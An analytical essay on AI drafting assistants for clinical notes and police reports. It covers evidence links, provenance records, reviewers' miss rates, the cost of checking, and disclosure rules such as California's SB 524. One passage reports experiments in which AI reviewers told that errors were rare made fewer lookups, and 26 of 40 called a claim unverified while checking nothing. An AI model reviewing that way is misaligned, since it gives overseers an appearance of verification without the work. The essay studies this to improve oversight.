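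Take a draft with ten claims and ten links. Six claims each have a link that fully supports them, and one of the six also has an irrelevant second link. Another claim is an inference that needs both of its links. One claim has a link to a passage on the same topic that doesn't support it, and the last two have no links. Eight of the ten links help, so precision is 80%. Seven of the ten claims have full support, so recall is 70%. *MedCite* also combines the two into a single score, F1:

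F1 = 2 × (0.80 × 0.70) ÷ (0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 0.75

Small differences in these definitions change the results. If a checker requires every link to support its claim on its own, the two links behind the inference fail and precision drops to 60%. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test for AI systems that write research reports, is more lenient and counts a citation as precise if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence. By that rule, the link from the invented examination to the patient's description would count as precise, because he did describe blisters. Buyers of a drafting assistant should ask for scores for each claim rather than each sentence.

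Published results from 2025 and 2026 mostly cover tasks similar to linking statements in a signed document to their evidence, rather than that task itself. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that models identified the right document more often than the right passage. On the biomedical questions, Qwen3-8B, given only instructions, scored 58.1 for documents but 6.2 for passages. In a clinic, the equivalent error would be linking a statement to the right consultation but the wrong remark. The passage scores probably understate the models' accuracy, since a model gets little credit for citing an equally good sentence elsewhere in the document. The two models tested are also much smaller than the best current ones, which may do far better.

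The study also found that on the biomedical questions, which came with five documents each, 81.8% of citations pointed to the first two. If models have the same bias towards the start of a recording's transcript, they will tend to miss corrections, which come later.

Checking a statement against a whole record seems easier than choosing the exact passage. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Chung and colleagues in which the best AI checker, with access to the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. How good that result is depends on how many statements were unsupported. If 90% were supported, a checker that approved every statement would agree with clinicians 90% of the time.

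According to HIT Consultant, the scribe company Abridge reported that its checker caught 97% of unsupported statements on an internal benchmark of more than 10,000 consultations, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, caught 82%. The comparison would be more useful if it included a current model and a count of false alarms.

Clinicians' judgments are also an imperfect standard. Fox and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which ten clinicians judged whether errors flagged in notes were genuine. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

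### A record for one statement

The stored record needs at least eight fields. The table shows them for two lines of the telephone note after the GP has completed it. The patient's words and the times are invented.

| Field | Temperature | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "He reports a reading of 37.9°C on his own thermometer this morning." | "Probable shingles, from patient's description." |
| Source class | Measured by a device, reported by the patient | Inferred when the assistant suggested it; the GP's own opinion once she wrote it |
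| Speaker | Patient | Nobody during the call |
| Source span | Recording 01:42–01:47: "thirty-seven nine, this morning, on my own thermometer" | Recording 00:31–00:52 (rash and burning) and 03:10–03:16 (aciclovir); GP's typed entry at 10:26 |
| Support verdict | Supported | Consistent with both passages, stated in neither |
| Author | Assistant | GP, after a suggestion from the assistant |
| Edits | 10:24: assistant replaced "Temperature 37.9°C" | 10:26: GP replaced the marker "[your diagnosis or impression]" |
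| Signer's confirmation | GP, 10:27 | GP, 10:28 |

The speaker and the author need separate fields because the patient gave the temperature but the assistant wrote the sentence. The verdict also needs more than two values because neither "supported" nor "unsupported" fits the diagnosis.

The confirmation field should record an action on that line, such as the GP opening and approving it. If the final signature filled in the field for every statement at once, the field would add nothing to the signature.

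Two more fields are worth adding. A permanent identifier for each statement lets the software find the record after someone moves or rewords the sentence. A version number for the transcript shows which text the checker read.

### What PROV and FHIR Provenance can hold

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV in 2013 as a general standard for recording how something came to exist. It describes entities (such as a recording or a sentence), activities (such as transcribing or drafting), agents (such as the GP or the software), and the relations between them. A PROV record can show that a drafting activity used a particular transcript and generated a sentence, that a later sentence is a revision of that sentence, and that the GP is responsible for the revision.

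PROV describes derivation, which is different from support. A record could correctly state that "On examination, band of small blisters" derives from the patient's description, and the sentence would still be false. PROV also has no built-in source classes or support verdicts, and it needs another standard, such as the W3C's Web Annotation, to point to particular words in a transcript. Developers can add their own attributes for all of this, but another company's software won't be able to interpret them.

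Many health systems exchange records using the FHIR standard, whose Provenance resource builds on PROV. The resource identifies the record it describes, the time, the activity, the people and devices involved, and the material they used. It can also carry a digital signature. Each person or device has a role, so one resource can show that an ambient scribe drafted a note, that the patient was the informant and that the GP verified the note.

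However, a Provenance resource usually describes a whole record or one version of it. An extension lets it point to an element inside the record, but systems often store a section of prose as a single element. The patient's temperature and the GP's remark about his voice would then share one provenance entry. FHIR Provenance also has no standard field for recording whether a passage supports a claim. A sensible arrangement is to keep the detailed records in the assistant's own store and export a FHIR Provenance resource that points to them.

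### Products with evidence links

Abridge's scribe links the text of a note to the transcript and audio. According to Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, when a clinician highlights any text in the note, the software highlights the matching passage in the transcript, and double-clicking that passage plays the recording. Instructions from the University of Oklahoma show clinicians how to open this feature from inside Epic, a widely used electronic records system.

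AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, provides the links as data for other developers to display. AWS's *Ambient documentation* describes a file in which each entry pairs a generated sentence with its source, either in the transcript or in background information about the patient. This separates what people said during the visit from what was already in the chart. AWS doesn't mention rating whether the source supports the sentence, or dividing sources any further. Its 2023 service card for HealthScribe warns that the links are "probabilistic insights generated by AI" and may be inaccurate, but gives no error rate.

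The newer AWS service also writes a summary for the patient, based on the clinical note rather than the transcript. This keeps the two documents consistent, but any error in the note passes to the patient. If the summary linked back to the note, the error would appear fully supported.

Independent studies have mostly evaluated the notes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a comparison of Abridge with human scribes over 710 emergency visits. Abridge's notes were similar in quality for adults and worse for children. The review also describes a trial in which 18 emergency physicians used both Abridge and DAX, Microsoft's scribe, and DAX scored 39 on a note-quality scale to Abridge's 36.5. Neither result shows how often Linked Evidence opens the right passage.

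Parambath and colleagues, whose team includes the summarisation company Abstractive Health, studied only how much clinicians liked such links. Forty-six clinicians tried the tool on invented patient charts and gave it an average usability score of 86.25 out of 100. The study did not test whether signers open the links in ordinary work, or catch errors when they do.

Police products seem to lag behind here. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Axon's drafting system, including its placeholders and sign-off, but mentions no links from sentences to footage. The system already keeps the body-camera video in an evidence store, so a link could take an officer or a defence lawyer straight to the relevant moment.

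### When a link misleads

The most common problem is probably a link to a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't establish the claim. For example, a draft might say "Blood test done today" and link to the GP asking the patient to book one. Speaker errors cause the same problem. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, warns that poor speaker labelling can turn a clinician's question into a fact that the patient appears to have reported. The linked passage would contain every word of the claim, so a hurried reader might not notice that it was a question.

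An inference can rest on several passages, none of which is enough alone. Parambath and colleagues' tool shows one source sentence per summary sentence, even when the summary sentence combines several. They kept this design because clinicians found a single location intuitive. One source sentence works for a simple fact, but for "probable shingles" the tool would show either the blisters or the prescription. The GP needs to see both, with a label marking the diagnosis as an inference, because the medical knowledge that connects them isn't in the recording.

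A link can also lead to the right place in a wrong transcript. In the orthodontic test described earlier, speech recognition changed "at least 16 hours a day" to "at least ten minutes." A note with the ten-minute figure would link correctly to that line of the transcript. Playing the audio would expose the error, if the audio still exists. The scribe company Freed deletes the audio shortly after generating the note but keeps the transcript, according to Freed's *How to view full transcript*. After that, the signer can check the note only against the software's transcript.

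Developers can point reviewers to doubtful words while the audio is still available. AWS supplies a confidence score and a timestamp for each word. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* proposes running several speech recognition models on the same audio and having a person review the places where they differ. Neither method catches an error that every model makes with confidence.

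Some true statements have no passage to link to. Abridge's *Capture a Physical Exam* tells clinicians that the software will write findings only for body parts they describe aloud. If a doctor feels a swollen joint without mentioning it and later types the finding into the note, a search for evidence will find nothing or, worse, find the patient's complaint about the joint. The record should name the doctor as the source and give the time of the entry. Hossain and colleagues allow for this in their evaluation by separating what a clinician's note shares with the transcript from what the clinician knew by other means. An assistant that treated every unlinked statement as suspect would push signers to delete their own observations, which are often the most valuable part of the document.

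### When the links get lost

The link between a statement and its evidence is often lost when the text moves into the official record. Abridge's *Accidental Recording in Wrong Patient Appointment* instructs clinicians who record a visit under the wrong patient's appointment to copy the note and paste it into the correct chart, because the software can't reassign the recording. The recording that supports the note stays under the wrong patient's appointment.

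Editing a note in two places can also break its links to evidence, though less noticeably. Microsoft's *Keep your DAX Copilot note summaries in sync with Epic* explains that changes in the scribe don't reach Epic until the clinician selects a sync button. Clinicians have to copy changes made in Epic back into the scribe by hand. Until then, the two versions differ, and links made for one may not fit the other.

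Even intact links stop working when the source record is deleted or the reader loses access to it. Abridge deletes recordings after a period that each organisation chooses, and deletes transcripts and drafts under the same policy. Microsoft's guidance for a nursing product, *How to explain and use the recording transcript*, says that only the nurse who made the recording can see the transcript, and only during the current shift. This restriction protects patients' privacy and may be enough for the nurse's own review, but a doctor who doubts the entry the next morning can't follow the link to check it.

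An assistant can store a short quotation of the supporting words in the record, along with the pointer to them, so that the quotation remains if the audio is deleted. A hospital or police department has to decide whether its privacy and retention rules allow this. Attribution in the text, such as "Patient says", is the last safeguard because it stays with the statement when someone copies and pastes it.

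### Why links cannot reveal omissions

Each link starts from a statement in the draft, so anything the draft leaves out has no link to follow. Citation recall doesn't catch omissions either, despite its name, because its denominator is the number of claims in the draft, not the number of facts in the recording. A note that read only "Patient says a rash came up yesterday" could score 100% for both precision and recall while omitting the blisters, the fever and the prescription.

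A signer might still find an omission by chance. The first draft of the telephone note left out the burning, but a GP who opened the link for the blisters could have heard the patient mention it immediately afterwards. She would not have heard an omitted answer about allergies that way if it came at the other end of the call.

Finding omissions requires searching in the opposite direction, from the source record to the draft. Hossain and colleagues have a model list the medical concepts in a transcript, together with the turns that mention them, and then look for each one in the note. This method can find a missing allergy if the patient mentioned it aloud, but not a swollen joint that the doctor felt and never described.

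## Getting the signer to check before signing

If nobody mentions a swollen joint aloud, only the doctor can notice that the note leaves it out. Vendors rely on the signer's review to catch such omissions as well as false statements, but reviewers of AI drafts miss a lot.

### What reviewers miss

In 2025, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One draft had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

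Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed each error, according to a digest by the medical reference service epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four others must have edited it without fixing the error. This weakens the case for safeguards that count edits, such as the Draft One setting that makes officers change a minimum share of the words.

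Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect automation bias. Most of the drafts were fine, so the physicians may have become less vigilant. That is plausible, but all 20 worked with AI drafts, so the study can't show how many of these errors they would have missed in a colleague's draft.

The study is good evidence that experienced doctors can read a draft, approve it and miss something dangerous, but it doesn't establish a miss rate for signed notes. With a sample of only 20 physicians, 13 of whom missed an error, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The physicians were also reading simulated messages from patients they had never met. A doctor who reviews a note was at the consultation and may remember that no examination took place, which should help. Other differences could make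 errors in notes harder to catch. Physicians needed only the message and some medical knowledge to catch the ketoacidosis error, but medical knowledge can't show whether a temperature of 37.9°C came from the clinic's thermometer or the patient's. A note also contains many more statements than a message, most of them true.

### Corrections in everyday use

Clinicians in ordinary practice edit more than the physicians in the simulation did. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafted replies and almost always had to edit those before sending. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, most GPs said they had to adjust nearly every summary, and almost all said the scribe summarised the physical examination incorrectly. One GP kept taking his own notes because he couldn't rely on the software.

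GPs vary in how often they correct AI-generated notes. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 UK GPs, of whom 141 used a scribe. Of these users, 41% said they corrected nearly all of their generated notes and 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. A GP who corrects few notes may have an unusually good scribe and simple consultations, or may not be reading the notes. The survey can't distinguish the two, because the GPs reported their own behaviour and nobody compared their notes with recordings. The 44% who found errors in 10–30% of their notes could also report only the errors they had noticed.

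Clinicians make many edits to AI-drafted notes for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians in California who used Abridge's scribe. Twenty-six talked about making notes shorter or more professional, 25 about billing, coding or legal protection, and 17 about fixing factual mistakes, including words the scribe had attributed to the wrong person.

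Some of the other edits restore the boundary between fact and inference. One clinician complained, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive". Another said that the scribe recorded a diagnosis as confirmed unless they explained aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it. But legal caution can also make a note less faithful to what the doctor thinks. One specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the diagnosis turned out differently. If the specialist has ruled lupus out, that edit records a doubt they don't have.

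A hospital that monitors how heavily its doctors edit would count all of these changes as review. A doctor who cuts every note to half its length would look careful even if they had never checked a dose.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

People buy drafting assistants to save time, but checking the drafts takes time. Users generally believe they still save time overall. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 80% of scribe users said they spent less time on documentation, and physicians quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) estimated the time saved on shorter messages at about 25%.

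Measured savings are often smaller. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of Draft One with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers assigned 42 officers to use the software and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports from opening the form to submitting it, and found no significant difference. The main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes per report with Draft One, but a few extremely long reports made that figure almost meaningless, with a margin of error of nearly 80 minutes either way. Without the longest 5%, reports took about 3 minutes longer with Draft One, on a baseline of 47 minutes, with a plausible range from 4 minutes faster to 10 minutes slower. A supplementary comparison of 6,084 reports over a year also found no significant effect.

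Axon advertised a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, claiming that Draft One cut report-writing time by 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that the figure came from officers' own estimates.

The trial recorded only total time, so it doesn't establish that checking used up the time Draft One saved. Adams and colleagues suggest that officers already used templates for common incidents, and that much of the work lies in entering data about people and property, which Draft One doesn't do. The officers' training had also stressed careful review, so they may have typed less and read more. The trial didn't measure accuracy, and it covered one department using the 2024 version of the software.

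The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, quotes Adams's summary of other studies, one of which found that an AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. The tool, evaluated in Hertfordshire, England, turns video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* adds that the AI statements were harder to read than officers' own. The witness signs the statement and may never have seen an AI draft before. Another study found that medical scribes saved about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments, which leaves little time for extra checks.

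### When a check is worth its cost

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that time saved means little until someone counts the errors that got through. His measure is the break-even cost of an error:

break-even cost = minutes saved per document ÷ extra errors that get through per document

If a tool saves 18 minutes per document but lets through three extra errors per hundred documents, it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than ten hours to correct later, on average (18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes).

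Lijo also works out when checking itself stops paying. He treats it as a search in which the chance of having missed an error shrinks steadily the longer the reader looks:

break-even error rate = average minutes to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing it now)

best checking time = average minutes to find an error × ln(error rate ÷ break-even error rate)

In his example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to fix, and missing it loses 600 minutes. Checking therefore breaks even when about 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5 ÷ 590). Below that rate, checking takes more time than it saves.

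Scribes are nowhere near that rate. With Lijo's costs and the 31.3% of notes in which Fox and colleagues verified an error, the best checking time is about 18 minutes per note. For 26 patients, that is almost eight hours a day, so no GP will do it. If good evidence links cut the time to find an error from 5 minutes to 1, the best checking time falls to about 5 minutes, and the share of notes with a missed error falls from 0.85% to 0.17%. These figures are rough because Lijo's model assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters. But they show why making drafts easier to check can be worthwhile even if the drafting AI doesn't improve. In the model, a more accurate AI mostly saves a careful checker time, while easier checking also reduces missed errors.

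Whether signers actually use evidence links in this way is another matter, which Parambath and colleagues' study didn't test.

Applying the break-even rate to signed documents has two problems. The person who saves the minutes often isn't the person harmed by the error, and an officer's saved time can't compensate a wrongly jailed driver. The signer also vouches for each document, so a low average error rate doesn't entitle anyone to sign one without reading it. The calculation is more useful for deciding how much to spend on extra checks.

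Lijo's model also predicts that a reader who overestimates the AI will check less, finish sooner and miss more. He tested this on AI reviewers, not people. A language model checked briefs containing nine financial figures, using a tool that looked up the original filings. Thirty per cent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew this rate, it caught every error. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. Reviewers missed errors only when they hadn't looked up a line that would expose them.

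People may differ. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study presumably read the message about the sick child, but 15 of them missed the problem. The closest human parallel Lijo discusses is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, in an average of 38 minutes. With GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting, 60% did, in 26 minutes. Lijo cautions that over-trust is only one explanation, and that people might also check less in an experiment because little depends on the answer.

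### Marking doubtful statements

Highlighting the statements most likely to be wrong may save the signer's attention, but the signer may then assume that the other statements don't need checking.

Let c be the share of errors that the software marks, m the share of marked errors that the signer catches, and u′ the share of unmarked errors the signer catches. If u is the share the signer would catch with no marking at all, marking helps when:

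c·m + (1 − c)·u′ > u

Suppose the signer catches 30% of errors unaided, close to the average in Biro and colleagues' study. Suppose also that, with marking, the signer catches 90% of the marked errors but only 15% of the others. If c is the share of errors that are marked, marking helps the signer catch more errors overall only when 0.9c + 0.15(1 − c) exceeds 0.3, so c must exceed 0.15 ÷ 0.75, or 20%.

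| Share of errors marked | Share caught with marking | Share caught without |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5% | 30% |
| 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 30% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 30% |

These values are illustrative, and changing them changes the threshold. If signers stopped reading unmarked text, the software would have to mark more than 33% of errors. If instead they caught only half of the marked errors, the threshold would be 43%.

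The better checkers seem to exceed these thresholds easily. Ye and colleagues' system found 90.9% of the contradictions the researchers had planted, which would give the signer a catch rate of about 83%. But a checker can do well on average and still do badly on one kind of error. Zhang and colleagues' LLM judge, for example, missed 169 of the 175 standing facts wrongly tied to a hospital stay. For errors of that kind, c is about 3%, and marking would cut the signer's catch rate from 30% to 18%. A buyer should therefore do this calculation separately for the errors that could do the most harm.

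Signers have limited time and will spend it on the highlights, and the job feels finished once they have dealt with all of them, so u′ might fall. Some of that fall would be reasonable. If the software marks 80% of errors, the unmarked text contains only a fifth of them and deserves less attention. The harm comes when signers believe the software marks 80% of errors but it actually marks 10%.

False alarms also reduce m. If a draft has 30 statements, one of them false, and a checker marks 90% of false statements and 10% of true ones, it will produce about three false alarms for every real error. Signers who keep finding nothing wrong will begin to dismiss the marks.

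Warning signers that the software misses some errors may not be enough to keep u′ from falling. When Lijo instructed his AI reviewers to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, 26 of the 40 described the 3% figure as unverified but checked nothing. He also cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading information restored the reviewers' performance where warnings had not. If people behave similarly, an assistant should avoid putting green ticks, "verified" badges and accuracy figures next to a draft. It could also mark statements by kind instead of by doubt, for example by highlighting every examination finding as something only the signer can confirm. This would give the signer less assurance about the rest of the draft.

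### Confirming statements one by one

Some designs go further and block the signature until the signer has approved each statement. At five seconds each, approving the 29 sentences of an average note in Asgari and colleagues' study would take almost two and a half minutes. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 92 of the 141 scribe users saw at least 26 patients a day. Approving every sentence would take them more than an hour a day, about five times the 13-minute saving, and they would soon learn to click without reading.

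Four confirmations per note would take about nine minutes a day. In the telephone consultation about the rash, the GP might confirm her diagnosis, the prescription, the blood test request and the fact that she didn't examine the patient.

The content of the assistant's questions matters as much as their frequency. "Aciclovir 800 mg five times daily: confirm?" is easy to approve without checking, which is how the faulty messages got through. An empty dose field prompts her to look at the prescription. As with Draft One's placeholders, she could still type the usual dose from habit, but she would have to produce the answer herself. Lijo's result also suggests this approach, because his AI reviewers failed by not looking anything up.

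### Recording the signer's account first

Reading a draft may also damage the memory that the signer needs to check it. Stanley (2024) makes this argument for the ACLU in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*. Body-camera footage and an officer's memory are separate pieces of evidence, but information that arrives after an event can easily alter what a person remembers of it. If an officer reads a report drawn from the footage before giving an account, the draft may replace the officer's memory of details that only the officer noticed. The court then has only the footage and a summary of it, which appear to be two separate pieces of evidence.

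Stanley adds that a draft can help an officer who wants to mislead. An officer who searched a car without good reason might use the draft to justify the search afterwards, citing a remark that the microphone picked up but the officer never heard.

Vendors answer that the officer remains responsible. "The officer is in control the entire time", Axon's Spitzer-Williams told OFFICER Magazine, and an officer must review and approve every report before submitting it. This settles who is to blame for a false report but doesn't answer the argument about memory, since an officer whose memory has changed can review the draft carefully and approve it in good faith. Suppose a draft says that a car crossed the centre line "repeatedly" when the officer saw it drift once. After reading that, the officer may remember several drifts and approve the sentence, because the draft helped form the memory they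 are checking it against.

Stanley relies on what is known about memory in general, not on an experiment with AI drafts, so his paper doesn't show how often this happens. Watching the footage before writing carries the same risk, and he objects to that too. But the precaution takes little effort. Instead of AI drafting, Stanley suggests that officers record a spoken account of what happened and that software transcribe and lightly edit it, with the audio kept. A department that still wants AI drafts could require the spoken account first and lock it before the draft appears.

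Recording the signer's account before they see the draft would also help catch omissions. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on legal AI, argues that omissions can be found only by redoing the work. That is a little too pessimistic for a signer who was there and may remember what was left out, but giving a short account does redo part of the work. If the doctor says "left knee swollen, no fever" before seeing the note, software can compare the two and flag that the note omits the knee. It can also flag statements in the note that the doctor didn't mention, although most of those will be true, because a short account leaves a lot out.

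Some clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues already summarise the visit aloud at the end to reduce later editing. At thirty seconds per patient, summaries for 26 patients take 13 minutes a day, so the practice has to reduce editing to be worth the time. When the summary and the recording of the visit differ, the assistant should keep both versions and ask the signer about it. The signer may have misremembered, or may have seen something the microphone couldn't pick up.

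### Deliberate mistakes

To check whether officers read their drafts, police departments can set Axon's Draft One to insert an absurd sentence, such as one about a flying squirrel, which the officer has to remove before submitting the report. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying of this feature that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it".

Planting mistakes like the squirrel is a reasonable idea, since it would give officers something to find, and Biro and colleagues suggest that people become less vigilant when most drafts are fine. However, anyone can spot a squirrel without thinking about what happened at the scene. Removing it shows that the officer saw that sentence, but is little evidence that they would notice an invented smell of alcohol.

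Believable mistakes would be a better test, but it is safer to plant them in practice drafts that nobody will sign than in real police reports. In a real report, the software could track the planted mistakes and block submission until the officer had removed every one. Even so, officers might stop looking once they had found the planted mistake, and a defence lawyer could ask why the department's software writes false statements on purpose. With practice drafts, the department can measure how many mistakes its officers catch and show them what they missed. This would also give it a measured value for u.

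### A second reader

Police supervisors already approve reports, but they may miss many of the same errors as the signer, because an error that seems plausible to one reader often seems plausible to the next. Suppose the signer catches 30% of errors and the supervisor catches 30% of the rest. Together they catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. If the supervisor catches only 10% of what the signer missed, the total is 37%. Either reader may also check less carefully because the other one is there.

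In an experiment the ACLU describes, 92 senior officers with an average of 22 years' experience approving reports rated 80 police reports, without knowing that officers had used Draft One for 20 of them. They could not tell which reports involved AI, but they rated the AI-assisted ones as less accurate, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. That difference is substantial, but accuracy was one of five qualities they rated, and with five chances to find a difference, a p-value of 0.038 is fairly weak evidence. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed rather than how well it matched the events.

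The reviewers approved both kinds of report at the same rate, so any suspicions they had didn't lead them to send the reports back. A supervisor who has only the narrative can notice a contradiction or a vague reason for a search, but can't know that a named officer was never at the scene. Second readers need the recording and the evidence links. Checking these takes much longer, so departments will probably have to reserve it for arrests, uses of force and a random sample of other reports.

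An AI reviewer can compare every draft with its source record, but the extra time may not be worthwhile. In one of Lijo's tests, the reviewer checked every line of 20 briefs and found nothing to correct because the drafting model had made no errors. Drafting and review together took more than three times as long as having a stronger model do the work alone. Lijo had not told the reviewer how reliable the drafts were, however. That is probably the right way to set up a reviewer, because his other reviewers checked very little once they believed errors were rare.

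## Meeting the rules on AI use, disclosure and saved drafts

A court usually can't see whether an officer and a supervisor checked a report carefully. In the Arizona drunk-driving case, a department representative told ABC News that policy required both checks, but the court had only the trooper's statement, which ended with a notice that AI had helped write it.

### What the Arizona notice left out

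The trooper had arrested the driver on 29 October 2026, alleging that he was driving over 100 miles an hour on the interstate and that his breath smelled of alcohol. The last sentence of the notice about Truleo described everything in the report as "based solely on the officer's account" (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*).

Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel, who heard the case, had to decide whether there was probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the driver had committed a crime. His examples of what an AI might have written included the officer's signature. The prosecution can still go ahead, but the driver missed his court date on 12 November after being released.

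The notice didn't help Fenzel because it fits at least two very different ways of working. The trooper may have dictated a full account that the software tidied up, or the software may have written a narrative from the camera's audio for the trooper to approve. Published descriptions of Truleo include both. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) mentions a version that turns an officer's voicemail into a report. *SB 524* (2025), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes Truleo drafting from body-camera footage.

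If the trooper dictated the account, the detail about the smell of alcohol came from the trooper. If the software worked from the audio and nobody on the recording mentioned a smell, the software may have added that detail. The notice's last sentence suggests dictation, but the commissioner had nothing to check it against.

Statement-level provenance would probably have answered his question. But a commissioner at a first hearing has no time to open a record for every sentence. A better notice would summarise those records for the few facts that the decision depends on. For the invented traffic stop involving the silver Ford, it could read:

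> An AI program drafted this report from my body-camera audio. The recording does not cover the smell of alcohol, the breath test, my conclusion or why I did not go ahead with the walking test. I added these from memory. My department has kept the recording, the first draft and my edits.

Even complete records can't show that an allegation is true, because a trooper can type a lie. Who wrote a sentence also matters less than the ruling implies. If software wrote "his breath smelled of alcohol" from a trooper's dictation, the trooper still has personal knowledge of the smell. That sentence is better evidence than one a trooper typed after reading an invented detail.

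Signing a statement normally means vouching for every word, even if a clerk typed it, and a prosecutor could argue that the trooper did so here. But the signature is weaker evidence that the trooper checked any particular sentence than it would be if a clerk had typed the statement. A clerk is unlikely to invent a sign of drunkenness, and signers often approve AI drafts without noticing errors.

### The county attorney's template

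*MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) disclosed an email that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office had sent to police agencies. The office's law enforcement liaison, Tom Van Dorn, sent it on 10 November, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). He acknowledged that prosecutors did not yet know exactly what judges wanted, and offered a template.

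In the template, the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation. The officer also declares that AI did not independently establish facts, determine probable cause or form conclusions.

This wording is more specific than the trooper's notice, but it is true of only some reports. Draft One writes a whole narrative from a transcript, which is far more than help with grammar. An officer who put the template under one of its drafts would be telling the court something false about how the report was written. The template is also a standard phrase, and if every report carries it, a judge learns nothing from it about a particular report. Departments should use it only where the officer gave a complete account first and the department has kept that account.

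Fenzel faced the question again after police in Gilbert, Arizona, arrested a woman on 12 November over a domestic disturbance. The officer's disclosure used Draft One's standard wording, stating that the software had generated the report and that the officer had reviewed and edited it. By default, the software does not draft reports involving felonies or arrests, according to Axon's user guide, so the department had presumably changed those settings.

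The commissioner found no probable cause for the most serious charge, aggravated assault, mainly because the report described no specific threats and recorded that the woman had not moved towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for two lesser charges, but gave the evidence limited weight because he had "limited information" about how much the AI had contributed.

The same commissioner accepted an AI-assisted report for some purposes two weeks after an arrest whose report he could not rely on at all. AI assistance doesn't automatically disqualify a report, even in his court, but two early rulings by one commissioner don't settle the question for others. In both orders, he asked for the extent of the AI's contribution, which neither notice gave.

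### California's first-draft rule

California's SB 524 requires more than a notice. It became law on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025), and is now section 13663 of the California Penal Code. It covers software that drafts police reports from camera footage and software that reworks an officer's dictated report, so it would apply to both ways of using Truleo.

Each police agency must have a policy on what AI-assisted reports contain. The report must name every AI program used, either on each page or in the body, and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign the report to verify that they have reviewed its contents and that the facts are true and correct.

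Under the enacted text of California's SB 524, which AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces, the only draft of an AI-assisted police report that an agency must keep is the first. The law defines this as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence", and the agency must keep it for as long as it keeps the official report. The agency's audit trail must identify the person who used the AI and any video or audio behind the report. Summaries of the law disagree about which drafts must be kept. LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, mentions all drafts and an audit trail of who made edits, neither of which the enacted text requires.

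An agency that followed the law firm's version would comply with the law and have a much more useful record. When the bill passed, EFF argued that a saved first draft would let judges and defence lawyers readily see which parts were written by the officer and which by the computer. That is only partly right, because comparing drafts shows who last changed the wording, but the fact itself may have come from another source.

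Suppose an officer types "smelled alcohol on her breath" into Draft One's notes box before generating a report. The software includes this detail in its first draft but doesn't store the notes. Anyone who later compares that draft with the signed report may conclude that the AI invented the detail. Keeping the officer's notes would prevent this, but the section doesn't require it.

The mandatory disclosure has a related weakness, because "either fully or in part" leaves open almost exactly what Fenzel couldn't determine. A California court with the same doubt could ask for the first draft, but might not have it at a first hearing.

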